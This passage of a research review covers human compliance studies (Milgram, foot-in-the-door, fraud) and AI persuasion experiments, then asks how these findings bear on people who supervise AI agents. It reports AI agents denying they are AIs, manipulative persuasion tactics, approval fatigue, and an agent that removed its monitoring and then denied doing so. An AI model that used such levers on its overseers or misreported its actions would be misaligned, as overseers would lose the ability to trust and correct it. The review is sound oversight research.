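Gina Perry, a psychologist who studied Milgram's archive and co-wrote *Meta-Milgram*, found that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prompts to keep people going. She and her colleagues also found that participants who thought the learner was really in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter, according to PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims* (2019). If doubts about the learner's pain made people continue, some of the obedience came from people who thought they were doing no harm. But participants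 described their beliefs afterwards, when those who had given every shock had a good reason to say they had never been fooled.

*Contesting the "Nature" Of Conformity* (Haslam and Reicher, 2012) argues that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the science he represented, rather than out of blind obedience. Supporters point out that the experimenter's polite prompts often worked, whereas his fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", always failed. But he used the fourth prompt only on people who had already resisted the first three, so this evidence is weaker than it seems.

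Experiments on identification have given mixed results. In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) ran online versions of the task and told participants that it would advance either neuroscience or social science. In two studies, participants completed more of the task when told it would advance neuroscience, but in a third they did not. In *The Effect of Experimenter Identification on (Dis)Obedience and Its Mechanisms*, Le and Caspar used real, mildly painful shocks and found that people who identified more with the experimenter refused no less often.

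Recordings of 136 of Milgram's sessions also cast doubt on the idea that participants obeyed out of devotion to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that fully obedient participants broke the procedure of the supposed memory test in 48.4% of their shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for people who later quit. Most often they read the next question aloud while the learner was screaming, so he could not have heard it. People devoted to science would surely have given him a chance to answer. Some of the gap may be due to timing, though, since rule-breaking increased as the learner's protests grew and the people who quit missed the later stages.

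Burger's partial replication, *Replicating Milgram* (2009), shows that the basic result was not peculiar to the 1960s. It tested 70 adults but stopped at 150 volts, when the learner first demands to be let out. In Milgram's experiment, 79% of those who went past 150 volts continued to the end, at 450 volts. In Burger's basic version, 70% were ready to go past 150 volts, so about 55% (0.70 × 0.79) might have reached 450, compared with 65% in the Milgram version he copied. This estimate assumes that people today would behave like Milgram's volunteers after 150 volts, which nobody can ethically test.

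Burger also had some participants watch another person refuse, and those participants continued about as often as the others. This conflicts with Milgram's result when peers refused. The difference might be because Milgram used two refusers and Burger used one, but one ally was enough in Asch's experiments. A single colleague's refusal probably helps less reliably than Asch's and Milgram's figures suggest.

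The experiments still show that many ordinary people will keep doing something that appears to hurt a stranger when an experimenter beside them tells them to, and that changing the setup can make most of them stop. They do not show that most people obey any authority, or that people comply because the setting is prestigious. They also do not settle why people continued. Some probably trusted the experimenter to keep the learner safe, as the volunteers in the hypnosis experiments did, while others were upset but didn't know how to stop.

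### The difficulty of saying no

Many of the people who went to 450 volts objected along the way. According to The Psychologist, the sociologist Matthew Hollander analysed recordings of 117 participants and found six kinds of resistance. Participants used these whether they finished or stopped early. Milgram thought that people dreaded seeming rude if they stopped in front of the experimenter.

Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, describe an analysis that sorted versions of Milgram's obedience experiment by whether people had to clash with the experimenter to stop. On average, 54.61% of people continued to the end in versions that required a clash, compared with 11.25% in those that didn't. The versions also differed in other ways, such as whether anyone gave orders, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of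 having to clash with the experimenter.

In their own experiment, which stopped at 150 volts, participants heard or read at least three times that they could leave and keep their money. Even so, 36 of 40 people in the standard version pressed every switch, so telling people they can refuse evidently does little when they can't bring themselves to do it. Among people who first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, 31 of 40 pressed every switch, a difference that could be due to chance.

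Telling people how to refuse may not be enough either. In the first experiment in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer*, researchers told some people that they could refuse a request and told others how to phrase a refusal. The second group felt freer to say no, but 70% still complied, compared with 80% of the first group, a difference that was not statistically significant with 174 people. Making one's own plan, which helped in AARP's fraud trial, may work better than receiving a script, but the two studies differed in too many ways to be sure.

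### Small requests and favours

The best-known form of graded commitment is the foot-in-the-door technique. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. About 22% agreed when this was the first request, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap three days earlier.

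Later studies found smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, a meta-analysis, reports an average correlation of *r* = 0.17. When two groups are the same size, *r* depends on the shares who agree with and without the earlier request, *p*₁ and *p*₀, and on the average of the two, *m*:

*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) ÷ 2√[*m*(1 − *m*)]

A correlation of 0.17 means that the small request raises agreement from about 41% to 58% if about half of people would agree overall, or from about 5% to 15% if only a tenth would. On the same scale, Milgram's refusing peers had an effect of about 0.55, though only 80 people took part in the two versions.

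The technique also worked only for requests that served a good cause, and it can backfire. Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999), in *When Manipulation Backfires*, found that people who had just agreed to a small request were less likely than others to agree to a larger one if the same person asked immediately. They were more likely to agree if two days had passed or a different person asked. Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, attributes such differences to a mix of motives. For example, a small favour can make people see themselves as helpful but also make them feel pressured.

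The laboratory versions are much shorter than the frauds they resemble, usually involving only two requests. People who answer questions about soap learn little about whoever is asking, whereas the investment manager thought each profit showed that the platform was honest. The small average effect is therefore a poor guide to how well a long fraud works, but it does suggest that such frauds don't work through consistency alone.

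The evidence on obligation is similar. In the zoo experiment described earlier, people who had just refused a larger request may have felt they owed a concession. The effect corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. But *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* reports average correlations of only 0.14 for what people said they would do and 0.08 for what they did. None of these studies tested a friendship that lasted for months.

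### The nine conditions compared

| Condition | Where it appears | Has an experiment varied it? | Were trained or forewarned people tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from outside advice | Fraud, high-control groups, interrogation, hoax calls | Partly. Allies helped in Asch's and Milgram's work but not in Burger's | Nurses who could consult colleagues mostly refused, but the drug was also different |
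| Dependence on the influencer for information | Fraud, high-control groups, interrogation, magic, hoax calls | Yes. False evidence and control over what people see both have clear effects | Partly. Navy trainees took in false details, but nobody asked them to comply with anything |
| Graded commitment | Fraud, high-control groups, interrogation, prison, hoax calls, software | Yes, with small average effects over one or two steps | Gap |
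| Time pressure or fatigue | Fraud, interrogation, some recruitment | Yes. Time limits and lost sleep both made people do worse | Partly. Distraction cancelled a warning, but nobody tested hurry or lost sleep |
| Claimed authority or expertise | Fraud, interrogation, hospitals, hoax calls | Partly. Direct orders mattered, but a prestigious setting did not | Nurses obeyed an unknown doctor, but no caller without a title tried the same request |
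| Rapport and obligation | Fraud, high-control groups, prison, software | Obligation has a small effect. Long friendships are a gap | Gap, apart from single cases |
| Harmless reframing | Interrogation, and possibly Milgram's laboratory | Partly. Results for minimization are uncertain | Gap |
| Belief in one's own immunity | Fraud, interrogation, phishing | Once. Showing students that they could be fooled made a lesson work better | Yes, in that experiment |
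| Costly or unrehearsed refusal | High-control groups, hospitals, prison, hoax calls, software, help desks | Partly. A plan helped in one trial, and supplied words had no clear effect in another study | Gap for gatekeepers at work |

The best causal evidence is that people comply more when they depend on the influencer for information. More people confess when they are falsely told there is evidence against them, and a magician who controls which card people can see can determine which card most of them choose. There is also good evidence that an ally helps people resist, despite Burger's result, but Asch and Milgram put the ally in the room. They did not test whether people would phone someone to find an ally, as Ruth would have to.

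There is also experimental evidence that time pressure and fatigue increase compliance, but most of it comes from single small studies. The evidence on authority is stronger for direct instructions from someone present than for titles or impressive surroundings. Callers who pose as police officers may succeed largely because they stay on the line and keep giving instructions.

The evidence that long-lasting rapport makes people comply comes almost entirely from stories such as Joyce Mitchell's in Clinton prison. Milgram's data give some indirect support for the idea that people comply because they fear the consequences of refusing, but the evidence for this also comes mainly from cases. Both conditions probably matter a good deal, but they are hard to study because no experimenter can spend a year befriending a prison employee and then ask for help with an escape.

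Some of the other conditions seem to do most of their harm by helping to create another. Believing oneself immune can lead to isolation, because an innocent suspect may turn down a lawyer or an investor may tell no one about an offer. The belief doesn't itself make anyone hand over money. Presenting a request as harmless works only when the gatekeeper can't judge the harm independently, and most nurses who knew what Valium does refused to give an excessive dose. Graded commitment makes refusal harder, as it probably did for Summers and Mitchell.

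These combinations are plausible, but experimenters have rarely tested them. A test would need to vary two conditions separately and together. Four of Milgram's versions happen to do this for orders and group pressure, and the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects. Combinations look essential in famous cases partly because a case with many conditions makes a better story.

The evidence in the last column is the weakest, because hardly any experiments have varied one of these conditions among people whose job is to refuse. The two nurse studies come closest, but both were small.

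### Personality and the choice of targets

Another explanation is that some people are easier to influence, and that influencers find them. Personality tests give this only modest support. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits. Only openness to experience was clearly related to conformity, and more open students conformed less. The personality questionnaire had two questions per trait, so it could have missed weaker links. In Le and Caspar's study, refusing to give shocks was associated with how responsible people felt and with their attitudes to authority.

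Personality can't easily explain why 1 of 40 people gave the maximum shock in one version of Milgram's experiment while 37 of 40 stayed to the end in another, because he recruited similar volunteers throughout. However, he ran the versions one after another instead of assigning people to them at random. Within the baseline version, 25 people continued and 15 stopped in almost the same situation. The 14 features that Haslam and colleagues examined scored 0.30 on a measure of explanatory power from 0 to 1, which leaves plenty of room for differences between people and for chance.

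Selection may matter more than the personality results suggest, because an influencer can find susceptible people without knowing what makes them susceptible. Suppose one gatekeeper in 20 would comply 80% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. Someone who calls gatekeepers at random would succeed about 9% of the time, while someone who calls only the susceptible ones would succeed 80% of the time. Criminals already select this way when they call known fraud victims.

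A series of small requests also gets trained and forewarned people to comply. In a long fraud, though, some of the apparent effect of gradual commitment may be due to selection. The fraudster sends the same first message to thousands of people and makes each later request only to those who agreed to the one before, so the people who reach the last step were probably more willing than average from the start.

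## How strongly can AI systems influence people in conversation?

Researchers studying AI persuasion randomly assign participants to conversations, so the selection of willing targets cannot explain their results. In most of these experiments, members of the public rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and the researchers measure how much a conversation changes that rating.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

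In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults exchange text messages with one of 19 language models. They instructed each model to persuade the person to agree with a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average agreement with the position afterwards.

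A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% further than a 200-word message by the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the advantage was 52%. The gain was about three points on the scale. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

In these experiments, tailoring arguments to each listener, which many people worry AI systems will do, added less than half a point on average. The model was given details such as the person's existing views, age and politics. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. But two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, and differed only in their later training, were 3.5 points apart.

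The models' instructions also mattered. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and models told to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Some techniques that campaigners favour, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

The researchers also trained a second model to choose from a dozen or more replies, and sent only the one it predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about six points to nine, matching a version of GPT-4o. Building a persuasive system therefore doesn't require the resources of a leading AI company.

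Fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate overall, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may be a by-product of making a great many claims. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model doing this eventually runs out of reliable ones. Consistent with this, telling one model to make up information led to more false claims but did not make it more persuasive.

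### AI against expert persuaders

These results don't show whether a skilled person would do just as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

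The first human persuaders were ordinary online workers. The second group had advanced through a four-round tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The third group were competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best performer in each group except the first could win £1,000. A later experiment added professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held around 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

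| Persuader | Number of people | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI at human speed and message length | – | about the same as coached debaters |
| AI without limits | – | about 13 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but they were not significantly more persuasive than before, and the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

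Limiting the AI's speed and message length had a much larger effect. It normally answered in under a second with about 294 words, whereas a debater took around a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI wait 92 seconds on average and write messages of about 55 words, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from −1.7 to 1.6.

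Even the best human persuaders do not seem to have been more persuasive than the AI, since none of the 318 estimates for individuals exceeded the AI's. But they were all typing to strangers, and the platform stopped them from pasting text or writing while they waited for a reply. A campaigner with prepared answers might narrow the gap, and a friend or a trusted doctor might do even better. Talking face to face could also widen or narrow the gap.

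Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Fading matters less when somebody needs only one approval, because the money is already gone if the clerk who approved a payment changes their mind months later.

### Why quantity of information matters

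Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the AI won because it delivered more information. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation without limits, and about 12 when it had to write at human speed. The limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned, each by nearly 12 points out of 100. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

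It is less clear why making more claims should persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or different people might respond to different arguments, so that a longer list is more likely to include one that works. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of persuading a given listener, 12 claims would persuade 46% of listeners and 37 claims would persuade 85%. An AI could then persuade many people without knowing anything about them, which might help explain why personal details added so little.

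The tie between the slowed AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain by the number of claims. Persuasiveness rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of claims doubled. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings and added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. The debaters made only about five claims per conversation, so at that rate the slowed AI, with 12, should have beaten them by over three points. Perhaps the debaters chose their claims better. The limits on the AI also changed its speed and message length along with the number of claims, and a person who receives 294 words every few moments has less time to think of objections than one who receives 55 after a pause.

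Participants were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). They depended on the AI for information, at least during the conversation, and most could not have checked 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after their conversation. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity persuaded people to give about 7p more on average than the comparison group. The AI, which was told to explain what a donation achieves, persuaded people to give 21p more than the comparison group. The canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, so the three-to-one ratio is approximate, but the AI's lead is clear. Four and a half months later,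 neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer experiment that tested whether an AI can build trust and then use it. The experiment imitated the friendly middle stage of a long investment fraud. For seven days, 22 people chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They had agreed to take part in a study of how people form relationships online, and did not know that one partner was an AI agent. The agent sent short, informal messages with small typing mistakes, waited before answering, and denied being an AI when asked. The other partner was a person with six hours of training in the same tactics.

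On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human operators with 18%. Participants also said they trusted the AI more, and they sent it 70–80% of their messages. One described it as "almost addictive".

With only 22 participants, those percentages amount to about ten people and four. The same people met both partners, so by the usual 5% standard a gap of six people is significant only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. The human recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some people may have found more useful. The human operators were university staff who did this as part of their regular work, and they were probably less practised and less motivated than real fraudsters. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The experiment shows that an AI can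 pass as a person for a week and keep people's trust, but the 46% figure could easily be quite different in a larger study.

Nobody in these two experiments had a duty to refuse. Giving away part of a small bonus or trying an app that a new friend recommends breaks no rule. But when Ruth decides whether to approve a payment to a new supplier, she has a procedure to follow, the money isn't hers, and she could lose her job.

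An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to how often a gatekeeper would fail. Suppose Ruth pays only when she is at least 95% sure that a request is genuine. If a conversation raises her confidence from 50% to 63%, she still refuses, but the same 13-point rise from 85% would lead her to pay, and the firm would lose its money. To find out how often that happens, researchers would have to give trained staff a rule, have an AI argue for breaking it, and count refusals. None of these experiments did this. Their participants were mostly members of the public, and few had any training in resisting persuasion.

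### Manipulation and honest persuasion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by misrepresenting facts or exploiting a bias. Rational persuasion offers reasons and evidence and is open about its aim. Manipulation in this sense wrongs people even when it fails, so the researchers measured how often the AI tried it separately from how often people changed their minds or acted.

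In nine studies, 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed the topic with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while others read cards that argued for one side. Both versions of the AI had a hidden goal. One had instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt, and the other had instructions not to deceive or invent anything.

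When the AI was instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its replies in the policy conversations contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. However, the two versions changed people's views on policy about equally often. The version instructed to manipulate did better on some measures, such as strengthening people's existing preference for an investment, but the two didn't differ significantly on most.

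Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. These tactics may not have caused the differences. For example, an AI may appeal to fear when it is already losing the argument. But the second pattern resembles how high-control groups encourage members to distrust outsiders, which leaves them with fewer people to ask.

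The AI was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries on nearly every measure. Results that vary this much from one kind of decision to another are a poor basis for predicting how an engineer will decide whether to approve a command. For ethical reasons, participants also risked no more than a small bonus.

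Other experiments tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it, with permission to lie. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, not a significant difference. The standard version did about as well in both directions. People who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI's arguments as stronger, and their trust in AI rose slightly more.

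The effect varied widely from person to person. Arguing for the conspiracy moved 7% of people by 40 points or more, and arguing against it moved 16% that far. These people matter more than the average effect to someone who needs only one gatekeeper out of many to give in.

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced its power to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and barely affected its power to refute them. The 2025 finding that made-up information did not help probably differs because true facts are available on both sides of most political questions. About nine in ten of these conspiracy theories were false, so an AI limited to accurate arguments had few to make for them. Requiring accuracy should therefore restrict an AI most when it is arguing for something untrue. It can apparently still mislead somewhat by choosing which truths to mention, since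 the effect did not fall to zero.

The false beliefs were also easy to correct. When the AI rebutted its own false claims in a second conversation, belief fell below its original level. This is encouraging, but the correction came within minutes and from the same kind of source as the false claims. Mr Lee, by contrast, kept believing in his invented fiancée after outsiders warned him.

A chatbot could try to plant false memories, perhaps about what an operator approved last week, by asking misleading questions like those the navy trainees received. The experiments on conspiracy theories measured belief rather than memory, so they don't show how often this would work.

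### Weeks of conversation

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied longer relationships in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to versions of one model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and personal. The warmer versions joked, claimed feelings and showed an interest in the user. The researchers produced the versions by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, so participants could not easily change its manner through conversation. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every working day for a month.

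In the first session, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the difference had fallen to four points. Yet people who talked to the warmer versions were six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month while their sense of being understood declined. Kirk and colleagues compare this to wanting something more while liking it less. About 23% of individual participants showed this pattern.

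Much of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when daily access to the AI was about to end. Participants were also about to lose a paid daily routine, which may have contributed. They could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. The odds of a participant saying goodbye were about twice those in a separate study, where people had talked to the AI only once. A month of conversations with the warmer versions brought no measurable benefit to mental health or social life.

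Moderately warm versions produced the most attachment, and the warmest put some people off. Reliance, which included acting on the AI's advice, was almost nine points higher among people who discussed personal and emotional matters than among those who discussed politics. An operator who talks to a system about databases all day is probably closer to the politics group, though those conversations last much longer than ten minutes.

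Other studies lasting a few weeks had mixed results. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that people who actively used AI grew more attached to it than a comparison group did, but their self-reported dependence on it did not rise significantly. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent on it.

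None of this research shows that attachment leads people to grant requests they should refuse. Kirk and colleagues measured attachment over a month but never had the AI ask for a favour, while Gressel and colleagues had their AI ask for one after only a week. To learn whether an operator who is fond of a system finds its requests harder to refuse, researchers would need to measure attachment over a longer period and then have the system ask for a favour.

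### Labels and warnings

Since August 2026, EU law has required companies to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether knowing this makes people harder to persuade. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults discussed a policy with a chatbot that used the fact-heavy approach from the 2025 research and was told to conceal its aim. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent notice, before and during the chat, that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

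The chatbot moved people by 12.6 points without an AI label and 13.1 points with one. Almost everyone in both groups already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information for them. Among people who had read the instructions, the shift was 6.3 points. They also thought of more counterarguments and rated the conversation as more manipulative, but were hardly angrier.

This fits the earlier research on specific, recent warnings. It is also a best case for a warning, because people read the card just before a single short conversation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the warning's effect to weaken as people get used to such notices. Half of the persuasive effect remained even though these people knew the chatbot's exact goal and that it had been instructed to hide it.

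A notice can reveal only what its writer knows and is willing to disclose. Gressel and colleagues gave three commercial models a human persona and instructions to conceal that they were AIs, then asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times. The models never admitted to being AIs. The campaign's card worked because somebody had written down the chatbot's aim and the researchers showed it to participants. If a system pursued an aim that its developers did not know about, they could not disclose it on a card.

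## Which conditions carry over to people who supervise AI systems?

Nobody has yet counted how often trained operators refuse a persuasive AI system, so the nearest substitute is to look for the nine conditions in operators' jobs. Some operators approve an agent's actions one at a time, some review finished or proposed work, and some work with a system through a long conversation. Below, "present" means that a condition comes with the job almost regardless of what the employer does, and "depends" means that the employer could largely remove it.

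| Condition | Approving single actions | Reviewing work | Long conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from outside advice | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Dependence on the influencer for information | Depends | Present | Present |
| Graded commitment | Depends | Depends | Present |
| Time pressure or fatigue | Present | Depends | Depends |
| Claimed authority or expertise | Authority absent, expertise present | Authority absent, expertise present | Authority absent, expertise present |
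| Rapport and obligation | Absent | Absent | Depends |
| Harmless reframing | Depends | Present | Present |
| Belief in one's own immunity | Probably present | Present | Probably present |
| Costly or unrehearsed refusal | Mostly absent | Depends | Depends |

### Whom operators can ask, and what they can see

Unlike a suspect isolated by police, operators can phone a colleague or go home. They may still decide alone, because a person approving commands often spends only seconds on each, and a colleague who doesn't know the task could not help much in that time. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually has three or four agent sessions open at once and checks on them when he needs to. For work that touches other teams, he goes back to reviewing each item.

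Supervisors who want a second opinion may find it easiest to ask another AI system, perhaps the same model in a second window. Its agreement is weak evidence if both systems make the same mistake.

Supervisors' dependence on the system for information is harder to remove by design. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to an average of around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Users who seemed to be experts on the task, and so were best able to check the work, received about 3,200 words per instruction, compared with roughly 600 for novices.

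Someone approving a single command at least sees the command, but whether a folder is safe to delete depends on its contents, which often only the agent has recently checked.

Reviewers tend to rely on whatever evidence comes with the work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six programming tasks with an AI agent. In two of the six, the agent's code broke a requirement but still passed the automatic tests. Although participants had read in their instructions that the tests covered only basic functions, they fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). When a test failed and a comment pointed to the fault, they readily recognised that something was wrong.

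Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not linked to success.

Asking the system what it has done may not help either. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had removed a program's monitoring to match another version while moving the program to a new setup. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI discovered the removal anyway. A record of an agent's changes can often show what it did, but a user who believes the agent's answer has no reason to check the record.

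### Permission that grows with trust

Many coding tools let users approve requests in advance. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without an approval prompt. Most of these rules allowed nearly anything. About 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

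A small agreement of this kind makes the next yes unnecessary, not just easier, because the system doesn't ask again. Experienced users also let whole sessions run without approvals about twice as often as new users.

Human oversight also seems to be less common on harder work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that some form of human oversight accompanied 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These figures come from companies using Anthropic's models in their own software. The gap is not necessarily due to carelessness, since a company might reasonably let an agent work unattended on a complex task if a mistake could do no harm.

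Trusting a system that has worked well is often sensible too. Suppose an operator has watched an agent take 500 actions, all harmless. If more than about one action in 170 were harmful, the chance of seeing none would be below 5%, so the operator can be fairly sure the true rate is lower. But an agent that takes thousands of actions could still do harm many times at a rate well below that. The calculation also assumes that future work will resemble past work, which turned out to be wrong when Lasse Collin trusted Jia Tan.

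Reviewers' trust can grow in a similar way. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." An employer can limit this by requiring the same review for the hundredth piece of work as for the first. Keeping reviews consistent is harder in a long conversation, where each answer builds on earlier ones and the operator may have made several decisions before anything looks wrong.

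### Fatigue and habit

Fatigue is clearest among people who approve actions one at a time. In Anthropic's test, they refused the dangerous command less often as a session went on. Anthropic and Perplexity, a rival AI company, have both named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this kind of oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Some of what is called "fatigue" may be habit, and the test can't distinguish the two. A person who has correctly pressed "approve" fifty times has also learned that approving is nearly always right. A break would help with tiredness but not with the habit, since the next prompt is probably harmless too.

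Reviewers and people in long conversations have more control over their pace, unless their employer sets a deadline or a quota. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Fixing code takes time, so the difference doesn't show that slower reviewers notice more. But participants rated themselves as more thorough on the tasks where they caught the defect, which suggests that some of the extra time went into checking.

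Visible failures may restore attention only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a task with failed tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the tasks differed in difficulty and only 18 people contributed to the comparison. The drop resembles what the habit explanation predicts, because participants seemed to take a single correct result as a sign that things were back to normal.

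### An expert with no rank

An AI agent can't arrest or fire an operator, and in principle the operator outranks it. It therefore lacks much of what made the hoax caller and Milgram's experimenter effective. Managers can create some of the same pressure, for instance by judging staff on how much work their agents finish, but then the authority belongs to the manager.

Expertise is different, because AI systems often have it. The general problem of relying too much on machines is much older than chatbots. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey covered studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the armed forces. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the review described both complacency, a tendency to rely on the machine, and automation bias as problems of how people divide their attention. On this account, someone who monitors a reliable machine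 attends to other things, which is a good use of attention most of the time.

Expert advice is hard to guard against because it usually helps. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer questions alone, then answer again after seeing an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

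Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right at first and the AI was wrong. They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the AI's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. They had rated each source, so they were not ignoring the evidence. But someone already half persuaded by the AI may also read its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused the whole difference. These physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, which a reviewer of finished code usually hasn't.

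Other research on experts is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four, experts did tasks like those in their real jobs. Other studies with those conditions did find a bias, but it was much weaker. Many of the strongest results came from online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

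In a trial of an AI system that helps pathologists read lung samples, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the pathologists harmfully adopted a wrong AI answer in only 12 of 5,264 readings, or 0.2%. The AI was wrong in just 120 readings. If the 12 were among those, as one would expect, the pathologists harmfully adopted about a tenth of the AI's errors. That is still much better than the dermatology result, but the 0.2% is low mostly because the AI was rarely wrong. A similar figure for operators would be reassuring only if their systems were equally reliable.

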